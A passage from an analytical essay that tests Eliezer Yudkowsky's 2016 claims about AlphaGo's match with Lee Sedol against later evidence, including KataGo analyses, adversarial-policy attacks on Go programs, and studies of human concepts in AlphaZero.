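| Unforeseen maximum | People expected a strong player to take more territory early, and AlphaGo did not | Not established |
| Instrumental efficiency | Professionals wrongly thought they saw mistakes | Related idea in the 2008 posts |
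| Apparent consequentialism | "It leads to a win" explained AlphaGo's moves better than any habit of play | Related idea in the 2008 posts |
| Cognitive uncontainability | AlphaGo's moves were often not among those professionals were weighing | 2015 |
| Strong cognitive uncontainability | Professionals could not tell that some moves were good even after seeing them | 2015 |
| Patience | AlphaGo did not need an early lead on points | Not established |
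| Context change and sudden turns | The losing side may not know it has lost until the end | Not established |
| Rapid capability gain | AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee in five months | Not established |
| Local capability gain | One company with one big insight overtook everyone else | 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson |
| Human-level skill is a narrow range | A close match was unlikely | Not established |

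The last three are about the pace of AI progress, so AlphaGo's style of play is not evidence for or against them. The dated statements also cover only the general ideas, not Go.

Most of the post is illustration, which can't fail in the way a forecast can. If the boards in games 1 and 2 really were even, Yudkowsky would lose an example of edge instantiation, but that wouldn't count against the idea itself. Whether the play was "unforeseen" also depends on whom he had in mind, since Go players who knew Monte Carlo programs already expected them to neglect the margin of victory.

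### Winning "by three games"

Yudkowsky made one forecast about the score. While game 1 still seemed in doubt, he tweeted that it would surprise him most "for either player to win by three games instead of four or five."

AlphaGo won 4–1, a margin of three games. Read literally, the tweet means that this was the most surprising result possible. But Lee and AlphaGo were to play all five games whatever happened, so the margin could only be five, three or one, and nobody could win by four. Yudkowsky therefore probably meant the number of games won, in which case 3–2 would have surprised him and 4–1 fits the tweet. This reading also matches his explanation in the post, where he thought it unlikely that the program would be almost exactly as strong as Lee on a date DeepMind had chosen in advance.

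The charitable reading is very likely right, but a scorer has to decide what he meant after learning the result, and someone who wanted to count the forecast as wrong could quote the same words. "I expect the winner to take at least four games" would have been unambiguous.

Even on the charitable reading, the result is weak evidence for the idea behind the forecast. The table compares two equal players with a pair in which one has a 90% chance of winning each game, assuming the games are independent.

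| Final score, whoever wins | Equal players | One player wins 90% of games |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6% | 59% |
| 4–1 | 31% | 33% |
| 3–2 | 63% | 8% |

A score of 3–2 would have been strong evidence against a lopsided match, so the forecast could have failed. But 4–1 is almost as likely between equals as between players this far apart. Although the forecast came true, the score is only weak evidence about whether Lee was outclassed, and no evidence about whether AlphaGo's moves would look strange.

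### Game 4 and the claim about mistakes

Yudkowsky's boldest statement about the moves concerned instrumental efficiency. He granted that AlphaGo did not play perfectly but held that professionals could not tell where it went wrong. He wrote of their criticisms, "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." He compared AlphaGo's errors to changes in share prices, which are sometimes large although nobody can reliably predict their direction. So when a professional preferred a different move, Yudkowsky assumed the professional was wrong.

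Lee had given him some reason for confidence. After game 2, Lee called AlphaGo's play near-perfect, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). Conn reported that when a journalist asked about AlphaGo's weaknesses, Lee joked that he supposed he had lost because he couldn't find any.

Game 4 was three days later. Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but did not realise this until move 87. He then explained that by "realisation" he only meant the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87 (tweets reproduced in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). So AlphaGo's evaluation was badly wrong for eight moves.

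Professionals found the flaw quickly. On the day of the game, apetresc (2016) started a forum discussion of Lee's wedge at move 78, titled *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. A strong amateur replied that, in the parts of the American commentary he had seen, Myungwan Kim and Haylee couldn't make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. Redmond reached the same conclusion by the next day, while DeepMind's team was still trying to understand what had gone wrong. These verdicts came after AlphaGo had replied, so they don't prove that anyone would have named the right answer in time, but they show that people could find the error without a stronger machine.

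It is less clear that Lee had found a dependable way to beat the program. Garlock reported Redmond's view that Lee had been trying the same plan since game 2, taking territory early, letting AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence, and then invading it. The plan failed until game 4. The news site beSUCCESS reported that Song Taegon, a 9-dan professional, thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better and that game 5 would be far closer. Lee opened game 5 by taking territory again and lost.

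In his notes after game 4, Yudkowsky gave up the strong claim. He thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", making many moves that only looked stupid and a few that really were. He also proposed the name *Kasparov Window* for the period when a program is partly superhuman but has flaws that a person can learn and sometimes exploit to win. The window might be wider than he had assumed.

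Yudkowsky's correction was fair, and he made it within two days of the game. But it greatly weakens the original argument, because assuming that the professional is wrong only works if real blunders are very rare. Once Yudkowsky allows for both kinds of strange move, he has to answer a professional's objection by discussing the position on the board.

Game 4 also counts against his claim that nobody could explain AlphaGo's moves better than by saying that they lead to a win. By his own test, anyone who could forecast a systematic departure from that explanation would have found an inefficiency. Go players could forecast such a departure without playing as well as AlphaGo, because they knew that it was a Monte Carlo program and that such programs make silly moves when behind.

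### A dead group in game 5

Game 5 is a harder case. In September 2016, DeepMind published Fan Hui's commentary on the match, with analysis from Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. According to *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016), the commentary includes assessments AlphaGo made during the games.

*Challenge Match* (Fan 2016) describes a fight on the left side in which Lee seemed to be in trouble. By move 57, many live commentators had found a strong continuation for AlphaGo. AlphaGo played something else at move 58, and its group died. People saw the better move before the program played a worse one, which looks like what Yudkowsky had ruled out.

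Fan did not think AlphaGo was repeating game 4. Its estimate of its chances had barely changed, and the dead stones turned out to be useful. Two moves later it played at the bottom of the board, where the stones on the left now spoiled what would earlier have been a good answer for Lee. Fan called the choice at move 58 foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and he acknowledged that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to finish the game, but he thought it was still not behind. Hassabis had hedged similarly on the day, saying that an early move looked like a mistake but might have been creative.

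Whether move 58 was an error depends on the goal. It seems to have lost AlphaGo points. But AlphaGo was built to maximize its chance of winning, and if the move hardly reduced that chance, it was a small error or none, and the commentators had found a better move for scoring points. This is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's position, but it relies on AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which had been badly wrong for eight moves two days earlier.

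Fan wrote in his commentary that AlphaGo's jump at move 40 surpassed the professionals' imagination, but that they all agreed it was right once they had seen it. On his account, the move illustrates cognitive uncontainability because they had not considered it, but not the strong form because they recognised it at once. Elsewhere AlphaGo's evaluations matched professional opinion. Many professionals asked why Lee had not chosen a different move at one point in the opening, and AlphaGo would have preferred that move too. When commentators found Lee's move 143 too passive, AlphaGo's analysis matched their view.

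### Were the even-looking boards really lopsided?

Game 5 fits Yudkowsky's suspicion fairly well. According to Google's log, the game was close until the very end, and commentators went back and forth about who was ahead. Fan gives AlphaGo's estimates of its chances of winning during the game.

| Move | AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 26 | 56% |
| 68 | above 70% |
| 80 | 76% |
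| 90 | 84% |
| 106 | 86% |
| 144 | 92% |

The estimates keep rising while the commentators disagree. Fan also thought Lee was pleased with his position at move 68, having just captured the stones on the left, and that this false sense of security made him too cautious at move 79.

These estimates come from AlphaGo's own value network, so they are not an independent check on its play. The network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79 of game 4, which it lost, and a slightly higher chance at move 68 of game 5, which it won. A 70% estimate should be followed by a loss three times in ten, so the loss alone does not discredit the network, but the unnoticed mistake shows that its estimate can stay steady while it is wrong.

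Game 2 fits less well with the suspicion that people could not see Lee falling behind. Lee never felt ahead, and the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes him calling the game "a very clear loss". He said this after the result, so hindsight may have coloured his opinion. Still, not everyone shared the commentators' impression that the board was even.

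Yudkowsky said that the answer would come in a few years, when several clearly superhuman programs could analyse the games. Such programs now exist. One is KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, which estimates the score in points as well as the chance of winning. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played exactly the same move as AlphaGo's move 37, after first making another exchange (one move by each side).

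So move 37 was a good move, and AlphaGo may have played it slightly too early. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it was not copying AlphaGo's game. But it uses the same general method, so the two programs could share a bias. KataGo's evaluations can also be wrong. Husna (2024) found that it struggled to match exact solutions to Go endgames.

AI Sensei does not say how many points AlphaGo lost by leaving out the exchange, and a verdict on one move isn't enough to establish whether the boards in games 1 to 3 were lopsided. To establish that, someone would have to compare KataGo's estimate for every position with what the commentators said at the time. The same analysis could measure AlphaGo's errors at move 79 of game 4 and move 58 of game 5. Yudkowsky was right that the tools would arrive, but the question remains unsettled until someone publishes the comparison.

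### What superhuman play looked like in 2026

Yudkowsky also wondered whether superhuman programs in general would win from boards that looked even, or whether this was a quirk of AlphaGo's algorithm. A match in July 2026 gives a little evidence. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo and received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points.

KataGo won the first game. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin was 28.8 points behind when he resigned, so the game had swung by about 47 points. Unlike in Seoul, the program started behind and had to gain points to win. But the result does suggest that small margins depend on what a program is maximising and on the state of the game, and that great strength alone doesn't produce them.

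Shin also thought he had seen a mistake. KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to a corner that made a month of his preparation useless, and after the game he said it might have lost about one point. Nate Morse, a Go teacher Lantz interviewed about the match in *Go lives*, at first suspected that the move came from a setting for handicap games, in which KataGo plays to make things difficult for an opponent presumed to be weaker. If Shin's estimate was right, he had spotted a superhuman program's inaccuracy himself, an idea Yudkowsky had laughed at. Spotting it didn't help him, because a move that loses a point may still be the best way to win if it confuses the opponent.

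Shin then won twice. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo chose a very long standard opening sequence in game 2, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board. Morse explained that Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo itself. During that sequence, a weaker player therefore knew much of what a superhuman one would do. This doesn't contradict Vinge's principle, which assumes that the observer has no machine aid, but it shows how much a player can gain by studying a program beforehand.

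In game 3, Shin won by 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he still would not claim he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Before the match, he had said that people cannot beat AI in an even game. The organisers had lowered some of KataGo's settings. Morse said another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals.

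Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that professionals could not predict AlphaGo's moves because it searched more possibilities than they had time for. Morse explains KataGo's strength differently. He thought that Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was best. This is one teacher's opinion about a later program. If he is right, professionals often consider the winning move but don't predict it because they misjudge the position it leads to.

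### Beating a superhuman program without playing well

The strongest evidence against instrumental efficiency in Go comes from a deliberate attempt to beat KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the network's weights. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo in particular rather than to play Go well.

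An early adversary got a version of KataGo that did not search ahead to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary had more points under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then blocked this tactic and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to positions per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move.

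The adversary itself loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

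KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. That stopped the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and new adversaries beat all of them. The first defence was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary found new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

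| Study | Target | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Wang and colleagues | KataGo after extra training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Tseng and colleagues | KataGo after extra training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Tseng and colleagues | KataGo after extra training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
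| Tseng and colleagues | KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| Tseng and colleagues | KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Tseng and colleagues | Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. The other attacks used variants of the ring. More search and training made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. Because the vision transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions. Tesauro had much the same worry in 1995.

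People can identify these mistakes in advance. Tseng and colleagues point out that a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. Anyone who has learned the pattern can see the loss coming while KataGo's estimate of its own chances is typically still above 99%. KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet people can still beat it this way. The term "Kasparov Window" describes this poorly because it suggests that a program gets through the window by becoming strong enough.

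### Does it matter if the mistakes lie outside ordinary play?

A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that these positions rarely arise when both sides are trying to play well. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to study, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did, and they needed a specially trained program to find it. In a normal game, a professional who disagrees with KataGo should still assume KataGo is probably right.

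That reply is correct for ordinary games, and it supports a useful rule of thumb. It supports less of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, because he did not limit his claim to ordinary games, and in Go the opponent helps decide which positions arise. Game 4 was also an ordinary game, in which Lee was simply trying to win. The claim holds up in a narrower form, that strong Go programs are nearly efficient against people who play normally and have not studied the programs' faults, though AlphaGo in March 2016 did not quite meet even that standard.

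The attacks also support the older claim about optimizers, because the adversary is itself an optimizer. It searched for anything that beat KataGo and found a plan that apparently no professional had considered in three years of using the program. The adversary played worse than an amateur, which fits Yudkowsky's remark in 2015 that a program can be unpredictable without being more competent than people. Once people saw the plan, they understood it well enough to copy it. KataGo's evaluation often changed only one move before the capture.

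## How far from human play were the moves when measured?

Expert reactions can show that a move looked strange, but not how rare it was. Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* gives a figure of 1 in 10,000 for both move 37 and Lee's move 78. The figure is a neural network's estimate, though people often repeat it as if someone had counted how often humans play move 37. Its meaning therefore depends on whose games the network had learned from.

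### Where the 1 in 10,000 comes from

Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, said in the University of Toronto interview *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that move 78 surprised AlphaGo, which had given it a one-in-ten-thousand chance. That probability would have come from the policy network. The figure for move 37 presumably did too, although DeepMind's page does not name its source.

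The "experts" were mostly strong amateurs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui. Its policy network learned from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. In 35.4% of those games, the weaker player started with extra stones. If the Seoul network learned from similar games, 1 in 10,000 is an estimate of how often a strong amateur online would play the move. A professional with two hours to think might play it more or less often.

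Silver and colleagues guided the search with the network as it was before self-play. That version worked better in the search than the self-play version, presumably because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play had concentrated the network on a single best one. So the figure probably does describe human habits rather than AlphaGo's own tendencies.

It is still a rough estimate. The network used against Fan Hui picked the human's move 55.4% of the time, slightly less often than DeepMind's best one. A network that accurate can still be wrong about whether a rare move turns up once in 1,000 games or once in 100,000. The search also rescaled the network's probabilities, and DeepMind does not say whether it took the number before or after that step. It is safest to read both figures as "very unlikely" and draw no conclusion from their being equal.

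### How AlphaGo could play a move it rated so low

In each trial, the search picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result so far of the trials through move $a$, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $n(a)$ is the number of trials through it so far, and $N$ is the total number through all moves. The constant $c$ was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. The second term is a bonus for moves that people like and that the search has not yet tried much.

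Suppose an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 starts 0.1 behind the leading move, a gap of 5 percentage points in winning chance. Its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √N, so it catches up when √N reaches 200, which takes 40,000 trials. Including the leading move's own bonus would make the wait longer. A move that people play 10% of the time would catch up at the first trial.

A large computer can run 40,000 trials from the current position, but they are spread over more and more positions further ahead, so an unlikely reply a few moves later may never be tried. That would fit the explanation that AlphaGo's search had not explored Lee's wedge at move 78 of game 4. A low probability delayed AlphaGo's discovery of move 37, and it may also have kept AlphaGo from preparing for the wedge.

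### How often people make one-in-10,000 moves

A move that a person had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing sounds like something nobody would do in a lifetime of Go. But a position offers about 250 legal moves, and many of them may be that unlikely. If all 250 had a probability just under 1 in 10,000, they would add up to nearly

$$250\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=2.5\%$$

That is an upper limit on how often people make such a move on any given turn, provided the network's probabilities are accurate. Over 100 turns, about as many as one player takes in a game, a person would make at most 2.5 such moves on average. The limit is slightly higher early in the game, when more points are empty. Before move 37, there were 36 stones on the board and 325 empty points, so the limit was about 3.2%.

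The true rate must be well below the limit, because the probabilities add up to 100% and people mostly choose from a few sensible moves. Silver and colleagues do not report how much total probability the network assigns to the unlikely moves. The table shows how the results change with that total, assuming 500 turns per player in a five-game match and treating turns as independent.

| Total probability of all moves rated below 1 in 10,000 | Expected number in 100 turns | Chance of at least one in 500 turns |
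|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (the limit) | 2.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 63% |
| 0.02% | 0.02 | 10% |

In the middle row, an ordinary player would make one such move per match on average. Lee and AlphaGo each have one famous example from Seoul. But people singled out those two moves, and either player may have made others that nobody looked up.

To learn whether AlphaGo was unusual, someone would have to run the same network over every move of the match and a large set of professional games, then compare how often each contains unlikely moves. They would also have to judge the quality of those moves, because the older claim about optimizers concerns moves that are both unlikely and good. A program choosing legal moves at random would make unlikely moves on most turns, and many of the unlikely moves in the KGS games must be slips or blunders. KataGo would have played move 37 after one more exchange,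 while Redmond concluded that move 78 did not work, so two moves with the same probability differed a good deal in quality.

The probability also doesn't distinguish between the grades of surprise. Before 2017 an early 3-3 invasion was unlikely because players had learned to reject it, while another move may be unlikely because nobody thinks of it. A network trained on human games gives both a low probability. The figure for move 37 therefore supports the claim that the move was *unpredicted*, but the case that it was *unconsidered* still depends on what Redmond said during the broadcast.

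### Had anyone played the shoulder hit before?

Professionals may have played comparable fifth-line shoulder hits before 2016, but this has not been established. Taken literally, the network's figure of 1 in 10,000 implies that somebody probably had. If each of the 160,000 KGS games contained one position where the move was about as plausible as it was in Seoul, the players would have made it about 16 times. A search of game records could check this, and finding no examples would suggest that the network's estimate was too high.

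Such a search would have to match the surrounding position as well as the shape. A fifth-line shoulder hit played amid a fight has a different purpose from one that, as in game 2, appears to give the opponent territory along the side. If the search found several close precedents in professional games, move 37 would be a known idea that the commentators had not expected in that position. If it found none, the idea would be new in actual play, although a professional might have considered and rejected it before.

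A commenter on *What was so great about Move 37* mentions a looser precedent from Lee's career. In a *ladder*, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. A ladder is "broken" if the chase will fail, so normally only beginners start a broken one, but Lee once did so in a notable game. Another commenter explains that the player has to make a few apparently bad moves before benefiting. People had therefore seen a champion deliberately make moves that looked like a beginner's before AlphaGo did, even if they hadn't seen Move 37 itself.

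### A program that had never seen a human game

AlphaGo Zero shows better than the Seoul version how much strong play overlaps with human play, because it never imitated people. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues checked how often AlphaGo Zero's network's first choice was the move a professional had played. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on the KGS games, which they describe as amateur.

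| Network | Learned from | Amateur moves predicted | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | KGS games, 3 days | 60.4% | 54.3% |
| Smaller network | Self-play, 3 days | Not reported | 49.0% |
| Larger network | Self-play, 40 days | Not reported | 51.3% |

The self-taught networks matched professionals' moves about half the time, only three to five percentage points less often than the network trained on human games. The gap might have been wider if that network had been trained on professional games, because it was six points less accurate on professionals' moves than on amateurs'.

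Silver and colleagues drew attention to the gap because the self-taught program was also much stronger. It beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn, and they suggested that it may have been learning a "qualitatively different" strategy. The measurements support this only modestly. Agreement with professionals was slightly higher for the larger network, which was part of a stronger program. DeepMind had changed both the size of the network and the length of the training, so the increase could have more than one cause. Still, if programs simply became steadily less human as they got stronger, we would expect agreement to have fallen.

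These figures are for the network without any search. The larger network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the complete program that beat Fan Hui. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so the 51.3% describes a far weaker player than the one that became famous. The network is trained to imitate the search's choices, so the complete program probably chooses the same move as the network in many positions. But we might expect the moves that surprise professionals to come in positions where search changes the choice, and Silver and colleagues did not measure agreement after search.

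Agreement on half the moves is also less impressive than it sounds, because Go contains many moves that any competent player would make, such as saving a large group from capture. Nor is it enough to make a whole game look human. If each move had an independent 51.3% chance of matching, ten in a row would match about once in 800 attempts, compared with about once in 450 for the network trained on human games. So even a good imitator of humans soon departs from any particular human game, and doing so doesn't show that a program is unusually original.

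AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting the winners of professional games than at predicting their moves. Its mean squared error in predicting the winner was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, on a scale from 0 to 1. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the figures in its table favour AlphaGo Zero. It seems, then, that the program departed from human moves but could still judge the positions that humans reach.

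### Which corner sequences survived

Go players learn many *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in a corner that should give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues looked for joseki in AlphaGo Zero's training games and illustrated five common professional ones that it had found for itself. They also recorded which corner sequences it played most often at different stages of training. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it favoured a form of the 3-3 invasion common among professionals, which it later dropped for a new variation.

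Other parts of AlphaGo Zero's training resembled human learning at first. After three hours it greedily captured stones, as beginners do. By 19 hours it showed the basics of keeping groups alive and balancing territory against influence. But it learned about ladders, one of the first things people are taught, much later in training. It reached many of the same ideas as humans by a different route, so at least some human Go knowledge seems to reflect the game itself and not just the habits of teachers.

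The joseki are consistent with a program that keeps most of what experts know and changes some of it, but DeepMind chose these examples. To measure the change, we would need to count how many of the standard joseki of, say, 2015 AlphaGo Zero still played at the end of training. The new variations support *unpredicted*, since professionals had settled on other moves. DeepMind described them as previously unknown, which would also support *unconsidered*, but players often try variations in private that never appear in published games.

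*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, April 2017), an account of AlphaGo's play between the Seoul match and AlphaGo Zero, gives a similar impression. Baker and Fan wrote that the program "knows modern joseki and usually plays accordingly", but they also described where it did not. AlphaGo played the 3-3 invasion earlier than usual and changed the sequence, leaving out some exchanges that every textbook included. This made its corner slightly less secure but gave the opponent much less influence.

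In the *Magic Sword*, a complicated family of joseki, AlphaGo often let the opponent build a strong wall in return for territory, then played as if the wall were worth little. Baker and Fan thought most players would not consider this variation. If so, it is a better example of an unconsidered move than the 3-3 invasion. In another game, AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, despite a proverb that playing there leads to defeat. Baker and Fan thought most players would reject this plan instantly, so it was unpredicted even though players knew the idea well enough to dislike it.

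Professionals soon tried both corner innovations themselves, and Kim Jiseok, one of the best players in Korea, won a tournament game with the new Magic Sword. One win is weak evidence of the variation's merits, but a leading professional's willingness to play it in a tournament within months suggests that experts could recognise it as good. Baker and Fan's remark about AlphaGo's usual play is more convincing because they were writing to publicise its innovations before the Wuzhen summit and had no reason to pick its ordinary moves.

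### Human concepts inside a chess program

Counting matching moves doesn't tell us whether a program chooses them for the reasons people do. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined AlphaZero's network itself in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They studied AlphaZero because it had learned chess without human games, so any human concepts in its network could not have been copied from people.

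They defined a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. For example, "has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while a score for king safety can take many values. They took many of their concepts from the formula that an older chess program, Stockfish 8, used to evaluate positions, and added 116 of their own. Then they ran positions from human games through AlphaZero's network. At each layer, the network represents a position as 16,384 numbers, and the researchers tried to recover the value of a concept from a weighted sum of those numbers. They scored the result on positions they had held back, using

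$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the true value of the concept in position $m$, $g_m$ is the value recovered from the network, and $\bar c$ is the average. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average king-safety score gave a squared error of 4 and the recovered values gave 1, $r^2$ would be 0.75.

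A flexible enough method might recover almost anything, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to recover random numbers from the network, and the human concepts directly from the board. Many of the concepts were easier to recover from inside the network than from the board, which means the network had partly computed them. Early in training, its evaluation depended mainly on material, the value of the pieces each side has left. King safety and how freely the pieces could move became important much later.

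McGrath and colleagues also compared how AlphaZero's opening preferences changed during training with the history of openings played between top humans. They found similarities but also clear differences. AlphaZero developed concepts very consistently across separate training runs, so the differences from human history are probably not just accidents of a single run, though all the runs used the same learning method.

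These results count most strongly against the claim that the moves were *unrecognised*. If a program represents king safety and mobility somewhat as people do, a grandmaster has a good chance of seeing why it played a move. The results are much weaker evidence about whether the grandmaster would have predicted the move, because two players can both care about king safety and disagree about how much material to give up for it. The method also shows only that information is present in the network. McGrath and colleagues point out that it cannot establish that the information causes AlphaZero to choose a move.

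A search for concepts that people already have also could not find ones they lack. The recovered values were often incomplete, so AlphaZero might have had such concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for them by mathematically comparing the features encoded in AlphaZero's games with those in human games, and found some that human games did not contain. They kept a concept for the grandmaster study only if it passed this comparison and they could teach it to another AI system, as a check that it carried useful information.

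This is the strongest measured evidence here for *unconsidered* ideas, because the researchers tested whether the ideas were absent from human games and did not rely on anyone's surprise. But an idea can be missing from human games for reasons other than difficulty. AlphaZero evaluates a position assuming that both sides will play as well as possible, while a grandmaster may prefer a move that is hard for a tired opponent to answer. Self-play can also lead to positions that people rarely reach. The grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's calculations, which suggests that people can understand at least some of the ideas once shown them.

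### What professionals did afterwards

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) is an analysis of more than 5.8 million decisions that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to rate the decisions and found that their quality improved significantly after the Seoul match ended on 15 March 2016. The players also made more novel decisions, which the researchers think may explain part of the improvement. If professionals improved by learning from AlphaGo's departures from human play, those departures were more than quirks.

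The improvement was not guaranteed, because people often fail to learn from innovations. The improvement supports the forecast, drawn from backgammon, that players would soon adopt a strong program's choices. It also suggests that people had not predicted or considered many of the programs' good moves, but soon recognised them and could learn to play them.

The date of the match is only a convenient marker, though, because much changed after it. Players could now study with strong programs at home, and they can memorise a program's openings without understanding them, as Shin Jin-seo's 50 prepared moves against KataGo show. Players may also have experimented more because AlphaGo had loosened their respect for tradition, in which case some of the novelty would be their own. Baker and Fan quote Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, as saying that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that everyone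 was now trying styles nobody had tried before.

The choice of program used to score the moves also matters, because a superhuman program will tend to give high scores to moves that people have copied from similar programs, including any mistakes the programs share. Most of the measured improvement is probably real, since these programs beat professionals so easily. A separate check would be whether human players who took up the new moves early began to beat opponents of similar rank who had not.

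## What would a fair test of the prediction require?

Nobody who measured how closely the programs' moves matched human play had first written down what result the claim about optimizers implied. More striking examples won't fix this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) presents 26 curated anecdotes about AI systems that surprised people, including move 37. The anecdotes show that such surprises happen, but not how often, because nobody counted the times a system did what its makers expected.

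A falsifiable version of the claim would be that a program stronger than the best human players will make good moves those players had not considered, and will do so more often than another top player would. This goes further than Vinge's principle, which implies only that some moves will be unpredicted.

### What to settle before the games

The forecast has to be published, with a date, before the program plays. It should specify the game, the program, the share of moves expected at each grade of surprise, and which result would count as failure. *General Social Agents* (2025) shows that researchers can keep to this order. Its AI agents, meant to behave like human players, played four new games before the researchers collected any human data on those games, so nobody could adjust the agents to fit the data.

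The forecast should also say how the researchers will pick positions. They could take one at random from each of 200 games, leaving out positions where one side has already won. They need separate games for setting the thresholds, and the Seoul match can't be part of the test.

The standard that a move is unpredicted if it isn't the experts' first choice is easy to meet. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) compares KataGo's choices with the moves that strong amateurs played in games up to 2015. The two matched in only 39.5% of positions, so most of KataGo's moves would count as unpredicted by this standard.

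A move could reasonably count as unconsidered if it falls outside the five that experts rank highest. People sometimes play such moves too, so the test needs a human baseline. Counts in *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) imply that about 4.7% of strong online chess players' moves fell outside the top five predicted by Maia-3, a model that predicts human moves. A chess program with a rate of 5% would therefore be about as surprising as a strong human by this measure.

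The baseline also varies with the players' strength, so it should come from players as strong as the experts on the panel. In *FML-based Dynamic Assessment Agent for Human-Machine Cooperative System on Game of Go* (2017), the Go program Darkforest's suggestions included the move played 89% of the time for professionals and 82% for amateurs.

A move is unrecognised if the experts on the panel study it for a fixed time and still rate it below their own choice, although it is better. The researchers should mix the program's moves with human masters' moves and ordinary mistakes, all unlabelled, because experts who know that a superhuman program played a move may praise it for that reason alone.

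Someone other than the panel or the program has to decide which moves are good. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) counted a grandmaster's answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so a different move of equal value would have been marked wrong. That is acceptable in a study of teaching, but not in a test of this prediction.

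The judge should also measure how much a move changes the chance of winning, because even a strong engine's choice of best move often changes with search depth. Carlson had the chess engine Stockfish analyse 89,692 positions at two depths, and it picked the same best move in only 68% of them. Many of the alternatives were probably almost as good. A fair rule would count a move as good if it lowers the chance of winning by less than, say, one percentage point compared with the best move.

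### Measuring what people expect

A model of human play can rank moves in millions of positions, compared with perhaps a few hundred for a panel. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which picked the move the human played in 57.1% of 884,049 chess test positions. It takes both players' ratings into account, so researchers can use it to estimate what a player of a given strength would probably do.

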